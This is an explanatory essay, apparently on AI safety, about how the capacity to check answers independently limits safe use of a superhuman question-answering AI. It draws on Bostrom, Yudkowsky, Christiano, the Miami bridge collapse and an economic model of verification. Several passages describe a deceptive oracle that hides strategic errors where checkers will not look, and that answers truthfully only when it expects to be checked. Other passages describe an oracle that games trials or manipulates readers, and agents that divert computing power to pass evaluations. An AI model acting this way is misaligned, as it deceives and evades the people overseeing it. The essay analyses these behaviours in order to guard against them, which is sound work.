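# Checking capacity as the limit on safely using a superhuman question-answering AI

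## Oracles, wrong answers and independent checks

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The word usually refers to a hypothetical system that answers questions in every field better than human experts do. Some of its answers might be wrong or deliberately harmful, and its users would often lack the knowledge to notice. One response is to act only on answers that people can check for themselves, but then their capacity to check would limit how much they could use the system.

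The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the oracle its name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference pages. He defended the idea in a December 2005 mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*, arguing that the goal of answering a question within simple limits seems easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world well. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources, and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on building more ambitious AI, before they launched anything that acts by itself.

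In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined physical confinement, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a system to do nothing except answer, and the weaknesses of the people who read the answers. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the same paper for a more pessimistic point, that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with those of its users. These points can both be true, because isolation closes the direct routes to harm but an oracle can still cause harm through its answers.

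Bostrom returned to the subject in the tenth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an oracle is easier to confine than a system that acts, and that it can have a fairly simple goal, which is to give truthful answers without manipulating the reader and to use only designated resources, such as a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. But an oracle that aims to maximise its accuracy over all future questions would have a reason to steer people towards easy ones, so Bostrom suggests giving it a single question, having it stop after the answer, and resetting it before the next.

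Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that people who propose oracles underrate what answering involves. In his view, to pick a good answer out of all the possible ones, a system must plan how to gain knowledge and choose among methods, and that takes goals of some kind. A recent line of work tries to avoid this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that learns from a fixed body of data. The effects of its answers never feed back into its training, so training does not reward it for steering events. It is unclear whether such a design would still work at a superhuman level, and anyone deciding which answers to act on should not assume that it would.

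Today's chatbots resemble the oracle mainly in how people use them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) notes that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. But most chatbots now also work as agents, running code and changing files on a user's behalf. Reasoning about oracles applies only to the part of their work where a person decides whether to use the output.

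### Getting use from an oracle nobody trusts

Bostrom's book argues that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful if people ask it questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to verify. Many mathematical problems are like this. Finding a proof may take insight beyond any human's, but a simple mechanical procedure can confirm that the proof is valid. The user can then rely on the procedure, regardless of who or what produced the proof.

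Bostrom concedes that checking answers outside logic and mathematics often takes a lot of time and effort. For those cases he suggests checking a random sample. If every answer in the sample is correct, it is very likely that most of the others are too. But he warns that this method cannot yield trustworthy answers to questions people have no way of checking, because a deceptive oracle may answer truthfully only where it expects that people could verify the answer.

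Bostrom also describes a more modest use, in which people show an oracle the design of a supposedly safe AI and ask it to name any significant flaw in twenty words or fewer. Experts would treat the reply as a hint and investigate it themselves, so the oracle would not need to be reliable. He would still limit the number of such questions, because every reply gives an untrustworthy oracle another chance to manipulate its readers psychologically.

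### One answer, from question to use

Suppose a city wants a footbridge over a river and asks an oracle for a design. The oracle returns drawings, a list of materials, a building sequence and several pages of reasons. The city's engineers read all of it and recompute the loads. If their figures agree with the design, the city approves it and a contractor builds the bridge.

The source of harm can be the question itself, if it leaves out something the questioner cares about. Suppose the city asks for the cheapest bridge that will carry five hundred people and forgets to mention the barges that pass underneath. The oracle may return a design that meets the request exactly but blocks the river. Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of its answer to warn the questioner that something of value was about to be lost. An oracle can be accurate without giving that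 warning. He also pointed out that it is hard to instruct a machine to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them", because what they meant is not a natural category.

The answer itself may be wrong. An honest error is a wrong answer given with no aim to mislead, for example because the oracle has the wrong figure for the strength of one grade of steel. A strategic error is a wrong or harmful answer that the system chooses because it serves the system's own ends and is likely to pass the engineers' checks. For example, the design might include a joint that satisfies every formula the engineers usually apply but fails under a load pattern they never test.

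Honest and strategic errors differ in practice because they turn up in different places. Suppose the bridge has a hundred joints and the engineers have time to examine ninety-five. If an honest error is equally likely to be in any joint, they will miss it one time in twenty. But if the oracle can predict which five joints they will skip, it can put a strategic error in one of those, and they will miss it every time. A check with an excellent record against honest errors may therefore be worth very little against strategic ones, and the engineers cannot tell this from the record.

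A wrong answer can also get past the engineers when they read the pages of reasons, which might persuade them that the joints are of a standard type and need no analysis. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants answered two-option reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant, and then answered again. An assistant that always argued for the wrong option persuaded people 48% of the time. One that always argued for the right option persuaded them 38% of the time, though the study does not treat the gap as a real difference. Once the experimenters showed the correct answer after each conversation, the figures became 21% for the wrong option and 67% for the right one.

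Those numbers are a poor guide to how often a bridge engineer would be fooled, because the questions were deliberately confusing and students who answered them alone got 47% right. The comparison between the two conditions seems more informative. Conversation with the assistant did not help people tell good advice from bad, but information from outside the conversation did. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar problem among people grading a language model's answers. Over three rounds, they tended to reward length and the number of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, so even a careful reading by a qualified person may not be a real check.

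### Independent checks and what they cost

An independent check tests an answer without trusting the system that gave it. For example, engineers can recompute the loads from their own survey, using their own software and tables of material strengths. The check is not independent if they take the load figures from the oracle's answer or run a checking program that the oracle wrote, however many hours they spend on it.

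Public authorities already apply a rule like this to human designers. Florida's transport department requires a separate firm to review any unusual bridge, using different programs and processes from the designer's. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes one such review in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019). On 15 March 2018 the 174-foot main span of an unfinished footbridge in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic, killing six people. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on one joint and the joint's strength. Construction Dive reported that the real load was almost double the firm's figure.

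The reviewing firm, Louis Berger, built its own model with its own software. It had bid $110,000 for the work, then accepted $61,000 and cut the schedule from ten weeks to seven. Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the firm and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time for it. The firm still certified that the plans met all requirements. The NTSB listed the inadequate review among the contributing causes of the collapse.

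The checking cost of an answer is the time or money that one full check of it takes. The reviewer's first bid for the Miami design, $110,000 and ten weeks, gives a rough idea of that design's checking cost. Checking capacity, also called verification throughput, is the number of answers that people can independently check per unit of time. A team that needs ten weeks per review can complete about five a year. In *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter, Grace (2014) remarked that a need for human oversight might become a bottleneck on the use of powerful AI.

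If the same team worked to the seven-week schedule, it would complete about seven reviews a year, a nominal increase in capacity of two-fifths. But if it saved time the way the Miami reviewer did, none of the seven would cover the joints. A figure for checking capacity means little without a statement of what each check includes.

A false acceptance is a wrong or harmful answer that passes its check. The Miami design was one. NTSB described calculation errors and did not suggest that FIGG set out to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer did not rely on FIGG's model, so the check was independent in the sense that matters here, but it was incomplete. An oracle's users need both independence and coverage. NTSB thought the collapse might not have happened if Florida's manual had required a qualified reviewer to verify the forces at every joint.

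### What a passed check establishes

When the engineers report that the oracle's bridge design has passed, they may mean that it is correct, that it is what the city wanted, or that it is safe to act on. Recomputing the loads directly checks only whether the design is correct.

Systems engineers use separate words for checking that a solution is correct and checking that it meets the need. According to SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in a reference guide to their field, verification ensures that one has solved the problem right, and validation that one is working on the right problem. The bridge that blocks the barges passes verification but fails validation. A conversation with the harbour master would have exposed the fault, but more computing power for the load calculations would not. NASA advises engineers to ask throughout a project whether they are building the right product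 for its users, partly because early corrections cost less.

This part of the check must also be independent. Grace considers an AI that describes the likely results of a plan and asks for approval. The description has to leave out almost everything, and an AI that is mistaken about what people value may leave out the details they would object to. City officials face the same problem if they judge the bridge from the oracle's own summary.

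Forecasts complicate checking because they can influence the outcome. Suppose the oracle predicts few pedestrians, the city builds a narrow bridge with awkward stairs, and few pedestrians come. The prediction was correct partly because the city acted on it, and a different prediction might also have come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the general point that several different answers can each hold once an oracle has announced them. The city therefore cannot learn whether it received the forecast it would have preferred by comparing the forecast with the outcome, even though that looks like the most independent check available.

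Safety is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on everything that happens when people carry out the answer. A bridge with a sound final design can still collapse during construction if the building sequence puts loads on it that the finished structure would never bear. An answer may also contain something that acts on its own. Bostrom notes that an oracle could reply with step-by-step instructions, or with the source code of a system that carries out commands, and people who followed the instructions or ran the code would lose much of the protection that confinement gave them. Engineers can finish calculating loads, but the list of possible side effects has no end, so they have to decide where to stop checking.

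People can sometimes make an action safer without establishing that the answer behind it is correct. Cracks had been growing in the Miami bridge for days when FIGG proposed to retighten the steel rods in the damaged part. No independent reviewer examined the proposal. The span fell just after the crew retightened the rods, killing six people, five of them in vehicles underneath. Closing the road would have kept those vehicles out from under the bridge, even though it would not have shown whether the remedy was right.

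## The argument that safe use cannot outrun checking

Where no safeguard like a closed road is available, a user who cannot tell whether an answer is sound has to check it or leave it alone. The speed of checking then limits how many answers the user can act on. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any answer from the oracle may be wrong, through honest error or because the oracle chose it to mislead.
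2. Until someone has checked an answer independently, users cannot tell whether it is good or bad.
3. Acting on a single bad answer may cause intolerable harm.
4. Therefore, users can safely act on at most as many answers as they have independently checked.

This is only an upper limit, because people can check an answer and still wrongly accept it, as they did with the Miami design. The conclusion also depends on an unstated rule that people should not act on an answer if doing so might cause intolerable harm. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster can agree with premises 1 to 3 and still act on some unchecked answers. The word "may" in the premises covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty, so disagreements about the argument are often about probabilities.

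People who hope to build an oracle with no reason to deceive, such as the disinterested predictor, reject part of premise 1, though such an oracle would still make mistakes. Those who rely on partial checks, audits or a track record reject premise 2, because they think people can learn enough about an answer without checking it in full. Premise 3 is false for low-stakes answers. Someone could also accept all three premises and dispute the conclusion, since people can use one checked answer many times. Asking for answers that are easy to check raises the limit on safe use but does not refute the argument.

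### How many answers a day

Suppose experts have H hours a day for checking, and one full check takes c hours. They can check, and therefore safely use, at most H/c answers a day, however fast the oracle is. If an expert would need g hours to find one answer unaided, the experts could find H/g answers in the same H hours. Dividing H/c by H/g gives g/c, so the oracle can multiply their hourly output by at most g/c if they check everything.

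Suppose an institute has 100 experts who each spend eight hours a day checking answers, so H is 800. Its oracle gives 10,000 answers a day. An expert would need 100 hours to find one of these answers but only ten to check it. The institute can therefore use 80 answers a day, less than 1% of the oracle's output. That is still ten times the eight answers a day that the experts could find without the oracle. Checking one year's unused answers would take the experts about 124 years.

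The institute can still use only 80 answers a day if it replaces its oracle with one that gives 20,000. If it learns to check an answer in five hours, it can use 160. Hiring another hundred experts also raises the number to 160, but the gain per expert hour stays at ten.

These figures assume that every answer passes its check. If half of them fail, the institute gets 40 usable answers a day and the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold. In general, the gain is p × g/c, where p is the share of answers that pass. With these figures, the oracle saves expert time only if more than one answer in ten passes.

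The gain is smaller still if the experts have to answer every question, including those the oracle gets wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of how workers decide whether to hand a task to AI, includes the rework needed when a check finds an error. If rework is included here, the institute's experts spend an average of 60 hours per answer when the oracle is wrong half the time: ten hours on the check, plus half of the 100 hours needed to find an answer unaided. The gain is then only about 1.7.

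*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of the limits on discovery by AI, reaches a similar result. When checking candidates requires far more resources than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many the system can check. But *NOVA* gives no general rule for dividing resources between generating and checking, because the best division depends on how well the system can pick out candidates that are likely to be valid. So a faster oracle may still help the institute by giving it a larger pool from which to choose the 80 answers it checks. If the oracle chooses them, its honest mistakes would waste some checks. An oracle choosing strategically could fill all 80 places with answers whose flaws the experts tend to miss.

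Real checks do not all take ten hours. If half of the answers take one hour to check and the other half take nineteen, the average is still ten, but the institute could check 800 of the quick ones in a day. Checking the same answer more than once also uses up capacity. In science, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026), an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If fifty hospitals each run their own ten-hour check of one answer from the oracle, the checks take 500 expert hours in total. Anyone who calculates H/c needs to decide which answers c describes and whose checks will count.

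### Comparison with Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know a similar limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/f times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find an answer, including ten hours of checking. An oracle that does the other 90 hours of work ten times faster reduces the job to 19 hours, a gain of about 5.3. One that does it a hundred times faster reduces the job to 10.9 hours, a gain of about 9.2. Even if the oracle answers instantly, the ten hours of checking remain, so the gain cannot exceed ten, which is g/c.

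The analogy with Amdahl's law is only partial. The law is usually applied to the part of a program that must run in sequence, where extra processors do not help. But two experts can check two different answers at the same time, so an institute can raise H for as long as it can find and pay qualified people. A program also cannot produce a result without running its sequential part, whereas people can use an answer without checking it, so the limit on safe use holds only if they choose to respect it.

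Amdahl's law also compares two ways of doing the same job. If the oracle answers a question that no human could have, g is infinite or at least unknown, and g/c is no longer useful. H/c still applies if people can check the answer at all, but c may be larger. An expert who works out an answer learns along the way why it is right, and may need much longer to check one that the oracle reached by an unfamiliar route.

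### Yudkowsky on decisive answers

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that there is no "pivotal" AI output that people could check and then safely use. He calls a use of AI pivotal if it is powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show the scale, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he does not advocate this. The essay, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone.

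Yudkowsky starts from the fact that people cannot carry out such an act today. If an AI can plan one, it must have discovered something they do not know, at the very least that a certain series of actions produces the result they want. People therefore do not know enough to work out everything else those actions would do, and the consequences also depend on a world they only partly understand. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner but cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody has discovered yet.

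He also gives a reason to believe premise 3. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. In terms of the formula, he claims that c has no finite value for a pivotal answer, so people can safely use no such answers, however large H is.

People may be able to check an answer they could not have found, as with mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for plans, because no procedure can list everything a plan will do. Still, people routinely approve plans without knowing all their effects. They restrict what the planners can do, watch the early results and stop if something goes wrong. These precautions work less well against a planner who is trying to defeat them, and Yudkowsky says that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan by an equally intelligent human who wanted to fool them.

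Much seems to depend on whether people could divide a decisive project into answers that they can check one at a time. Yudkowsky argues that people have looked for an act that is both pivotal and weak enough to be safe and have found none, and that stopping every other developer would take a great deal of power. These arguments cast doubt on such a project but do not rule it out. People who tried it would also have to check how the answers work together, which may be the hardest part.

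Even if Yudkowsky is right, an oracle that designs bridges or drugs would still be worth having. His objection is that these uses would do nothing to stop someone else from building a more dangerous system.

### An economic model of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a related argument about the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Their working paper argues that as computing power grows, the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it, which depends on scarce human experience. The core model arranges all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task two costs:

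- cost to automate task i = i / K
- cost to verify task i = w × t(i) / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI, S is the stock of human experience, and w is the wage. The feedback delay, t(i), is the time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Automating a task is worthwhile if it costs less than the wage, and verifying the result is worthwhile if it costs less than a budget, B. These two thresholds divide tasks into four regimes.

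| Regime | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is verification within budget? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | AI does the work and people verify it |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Firms are tempted to use AI without verifying its work |
| Human Manual or Artisan Zone | No | Yes | People do work that others can verify |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | People do work that others cannot affordably verify |

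It follows that people can afford to verify a task only if its feedback delay is shorter than B × S/w, so halving their experience halves that limit. With enough computing power, automating any task costs less than the wage. Firms can therefore automate every task, but the share they can both automate and verify can never exceed the share they can afford to verify.

The paper's main measure of risk is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. This measure can be misleading. If AI can affordably do one half of all tasks and people can affordably verify only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody can afford to verify anything the AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the real danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and they use the gap as a rough guide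 to that danger.

Two further equations describe how experience and alignment change over time. Experience grows as people do practical work or practise in simulations, and fades at a constant rate. The paper argues that automation removes the work that junior employees used to learn from, so experience declines and verification becomes more expensive unless simulated practice makes up the difference. Alignment, the degree to which AI does what people intend, rises with human oversight and falls when the gap is wide. In the long run it settles at T/(T + ηG), where T is the share of human time spent on oversight, G is the gap and η measures how strongly the gap affects alignment. With η at 1 and G at 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise alignment from 0.2 to about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

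The model also gives a rule for how much AI to use. The harm from AI is (1 − a)(1 − s)L, where a is alignment, s is the verified share of AI work and L is the total amount of AI work. If society will tolerate harm of at most M, it can use AI up to L = M/((1 − a)(1 − s)). If a is 0.9, for example, raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the amount of AI work that society can accept. This rule is less strict than the argument about oracles because it allows some unverified work as long as the total harm stays within M. It also adds up harm across many tasks, so it is a poor guide to answers where a single failure would be intolerable.

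### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some of the paper's most important conclusions come from its assumptions. In its model, alignment decays whenever people stop overseeing AI and a positive gap remains, so an AI that stays honest without supervision is impossible. Because the model assumes something like premise 1, it cannot be evidence for that premise. The authors also assume that people do less practical work as AI improves, and they cite some evidence for this, including a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

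The core model has no fixed number of checks per day. Whether firms can afford to verify a task depends on its price, so doubling the amount of AI work leaves the verified share unchanged. The paper does argue, mostly in words, that experts cannot keep up with a growing volume of AI work and will have to check samples, but it leaves the full mathematics to a later version.

Their cost of verification also differs from c, because it rises with the feedback delay as well as with the time a check takes. They reason that whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome becomes clear. For example, an investor might review a company in a day and then wait ten years to learn whether the investment was good. But the investor can wait on many investments at once, so a long delay need not reduce the number of checks per day.

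The paper describes verification as the binding constraint on economic growth, but its formula for labour supports a weaker claim. Effective labour is N^(1−α) × W^α, where N is human steering and verification, W is measurable work, including verified work by AI, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a hundredfold increase in W multiplies effective labour by ten without any increase in N. Each addition to W helps less than the one before, but the formula sets no ceiling. A ceiling like H/c would require the further assumption that each unit of AI work needs some minimum amount of checking.

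In the core model, more experienced people verify work more cheaply. In an extension of the model, however, verification by the best experts becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their experience, as the authors suggest may happen. Training more experts may still help, for example by lowering those wages, but the effect on cost is less certain than the core model implies.

### Criticism and a rival model

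In his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark (2026, *Import AI 447*) called the paper fun but asked whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, though he added that there was no real way to know. He also thought the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument. Whether AI wrote parts of the paper does not affect whether its results follow from its equations. But his complaint about the theory has some merit, since the core equations contain no limit on the number of checks.

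*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with help from AI, takes up Clark's criticism and adds two objections. The first is that an AI as capable as the paper assumes would not need people to verify its work. This may be true of honest errors, but a very capable AI could also be better at deceiving people, so ability alone does not make it trustworthy. The second is that doctors, lawyers and engineers already have to approve work under licences they could lose, which gives them a strong reason to check it. The paper partly allows for this by predicting that firms will pay for expert verification where failures are costly to them, as in healthcare and finance.

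The authors do not appear to have replied to either critic, but Catalini answered similar questions in Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. The interviewer asked whether using technology to help people verify AI would just create more technology to verify. Catalini agreed that it could add new risks, and said the solution was to build tools that condense an AI's behaviour into signals people can audit, much as a cockpit does for a pilot. That would reduce c, but the check would be independent only if people could confirm the readings without trusting the AI. Catalini also accepted that the model fits software best, because programmers get fast feedback and have many automated tests. He expected it to extend to fields such as legal review and medical triage as more of their work becomes measurable.

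In a different model, markets play a larger role in restraining AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers AI agents that can divert computing capacity from their owners' work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agents also value their firms' profits, so they stop diverting more capacity when the lost profit would outweigh the extra reward. When many agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. This makes useful AI work more profitable, which encourages the agents to divert less.

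In Pinter's model, spending more on verification does not necessarily make people better off, because when all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. But market prices restrain an agent only if it cares about profits, and even then a growing risk of economy-wide losses can weaken the effect. Users of an oracle that might be deceptive have no reason to assume it shares their interest in profits.

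### Safe use, economic growth and actual use

The claim that checking limits safe use depends on the premises about error, ignorance and harm. It would hold for a single hospital with a single oracle, whatever happened to the wider economy. It is easy to confuse with the claims that checking limits economic growth and that checking limits how much people actually use AI.

The claim about growth depends on how much of the economy's output needs extensive checking. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* cites Catalini and colleagues to argue that checking can cancel the benefits of AI where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to see. It also cites a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial is weak evidence about the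 economy as a whole, since it covered one kind of work and much earlier tools than those of late 2026. The article accepts that AI can speed up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test. If most growth came from such work, the economy could grow quickly while the institute remained limited to 80 answers a day.

The claim about actual use is false wherever people act on unchecked answers. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and some choose to delegate a task without checking the result. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can cause a sudden switch from careful checking to none.

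Catalini and colleagues derive a similar result for firms. Each firm pays the full cost of its verification but may bear only part of the harm its AI causes, so it verifies less than would be best for society. As the part it bears falls towards zero, so does the amount it verifies. An article on the paper from MIT Sloan, where Catalini is a research scientist, recommends building verification and safety into the way people use AI, for example by investing in tools that monitor its output.

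An institute that can check 80 answers a day might therefore use far more than 80. Suppose its staff act on 500 a day, of which 420 are unchecked, and one unchecked answer in a thousand would cause serious harm. The institute should then expect about three seriously harmful answers a week. To find out whether staff are using more answers than they check, managers would have to count both.

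## Deciding which answers need a check before use

An institute that acts on 500 answers a day and checks 80 of them can lower its risk without hiring anyone by choosing carefully which 80 to check. The choice depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do, whether people could undo that damage, and how long the error would take to show.

Suppose a delivery firm asks an oracle to plan the routes for each of its depots. A bad plan wastes at most £150 a day, drivers notice it within two days, and going back to the old routes costs £100, so one wrong answer costs at most £400. A full check takes an expert ten hours at £50 an hour, or £500. Because a check costs more than the worst error, the firm should use the routes without checking them and correct the bad ones. It does not need to know how often the oracle is wrong, which nobody can be sure of when the oracle may be choosing its errors.

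A wrong answer about how deep to lay a building's foundations, by contrast, may stay hidden until the walls crack years later, and repairs could cost £2 million. Even if only one foundation-depth answer in a hundred is wrong, the expected loss is £20,000 per answer, forty times the price of the check. Catalini and colleagues suggest that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could judge such output in seconds.

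Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI output people could undo. It sampled 998,481 actions that Claude models took through other software, such as editing a file or sending an email. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and the vast majority carried little risk. If the same share held for the institute's oracle, about 80 of its 10,000 daily answers would be irreversible, which happens to be the number its experts can check.

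That match is a coincidence, and the data only weakly support a policy. Claude classified the actions, some of which may have been simulations. Anthropic also had to judge each action in isolation, so it could not assess the combined effect of several reversible actions. Harm can be severe even if people can eventually reverse it, as when a hospital loses its computer systems for a day.

Sorting answers also takes time. At one minute per answer, the institute would spend 167 hours a day sorting 10,000 answers and would have time left for only 63 checks. It would do better to decide in advance which kinds of question need their answers checked. People should decide this without the oracle's advice, because a deceptive oracle could describe a dangerous answer as harmless.

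### Correcting errors after use

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions could do unacceptable harm. Christiano drew the distinction to isolate part of a research problem. When stakes are low, developers do not have to anticipate every tricky case, because they can train the system on the cases that arise.

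Let ρ be the most harm any single decision can do, and k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on the results. The system can then do about ρk of harm before it is corrected. Christiano aims to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always did what people intended, to at most a constant times ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise that limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But the limit is of little use unless ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The standard proof also covers only convex training problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Christiano has informal reasons to expect a similar result for neural networks.

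An oracle's users may be unable to retrain it, but they can reverse a decision or stop asking that kind of question. For them, correction after use can replace checking before it under four conditions:

- No single answer can do much damage.
- Errors show quickly, before many more answers of the same kind go into use.
- People can tell a bad result from a good one when they see it.
- The system cannot seize resources or interfere with the correction before people respond.

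Users may overlook the need to recognise bad results. The delivery firm finds out that an answer was bad when its vans arrive late, but a school that adopts a teaching method from an oracle may never learn that another method would have worked better. The outcome can partly replace an independent check, but only if somebody measures it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the distinction to an AI that does research inside an AI company. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. They assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and define Z as the number of bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. If the system takes n actions and a share ε of them are bad, it takes about nε bad actions. With 1,000 actions and an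 error rate of 1%, it takes about ten, which is tolerable if Z is 50 but not if Z is five.

In a high-stakes setting, a single bad action may be enough to cause serious harm, and retraining the system afterward would come too late. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Even in their scenario, the finished paper goes through a more extensive check before anyone uses it.

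### Small errors with one cause

The delivery firm's calculation treated each depot separately. If 500 depots receive bad routes on the same morning, the loss could be well above £200,000 (500 × £400), because pharmacies would run out of medicines and the firm could not hire enough spare vans.

An average error rate does not show the risk of many errors on the same day. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers a day and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, for an average of ten errors a day. If the errors are independent, a typical day will have about ten and almost no day will have more than 25. But if they all come from a single flaw that appears on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 answers will be wrong on that day and none will be wrong on the other 99.

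Some evidence suggests that AI errors have common causes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies to forecast 568 events that had already been decided. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of that correlation must come from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. The models were also old by late 2026. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and more accurate models agreed more often.

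Models may share mistakes because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The explanation hardly matters to a user, because a second company's model may repeat the first one's mistake whatever the cause. Errors in a single oracle's answers seem at least as likely to be correlated.

The firm could limit its losses by trying new routes at five depots for two days before using them at the rest. It could lose at most £2,000 in the trial. The trial would catch an accidental error that affects every depot, but an oracle with information about the trial could give good routes to those five depots and bad ones to the rest.

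Harm can also build up too slowly for any trial to catch. Christiano argues that even a world with so many safeguards that nothing important can change quickly could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre after each run so that bad actions cannot accumulate across runs. They concede that separate runs might still coordinate, because the same underlying system produces them all. An institute that skips checks on small answers should therefore limit both the harm each one could do and the number of related answers it uses unchecked.

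### One check, many uses

Checking capacity limits how many new answers people can safely accept, but not how often they can use each accepted answer. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) bases a theory of economic growth on a similar fact about instructions: once someone has paid to create them, people can reuse them at no additional cost. Economists call such goods nonrival because one person's use does not limit anyone else's. Romer's examples include mathematical results, software and blueprints.

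If an answer takes effort c to check and people use it n times, the checking effort per use is c/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The value of one check therefore has no fixed limit. A theorem is the clearest example, because its proof needs to be checked only once. A drug comes close. One set of trials can support the treatment of millions of patients, but manufacturers must still test each batch and doctors must decide whether the drug suits each patient.

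Suppose a government has to calculate a million pensions. If it asks the oracle for each amount and an official takes six minutes to check each one, the checks take 100,000 hours, or 125 working days for the institute's 100 experts. The government could instead ask for a program that calculates pensions and have the experts spend 2,000 hours checking it against the law. That would take them two and a half days, an average of about seven seconds per pension. Checking the program takes less time than checking each amount if there are more than 20,000 pensions, and the next million require no more checking unless the law changes. But officials must run the program on their own computers, since an oracle that ran it for them could report different results.

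In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark recommends that a person write down exactly what a program must do, and that the AI supply both the program and a proof that it does so. The person then needs to trust only a small proof checker. Tegmark conjectures that as AI becomes more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of its knowledge as proven programs. If he is wrong, people will still be able to get much of an oracle's knowledge only one answer at a time.

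In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used file compression program, in Lean, a language for writing programs together with machine-checkable proofs. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, at every compression level. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the conversion took about a week and the proof ran to 32,000 lines. One proof covers every file, so nobody has to compare each file with its decompressed copy. De Moura, whose team develops Lean, calls such verified components a permanent public good.

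The proof applies only to files smaller than one gibibyte, or about 1.07 billion bytes. It also does not show that the program makes files smaller, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same equation. In the blog post *Who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes having a Claude agent test the verified program on unusual inputs more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the Lean software that runs the code and another fault in an unverified part of the program.

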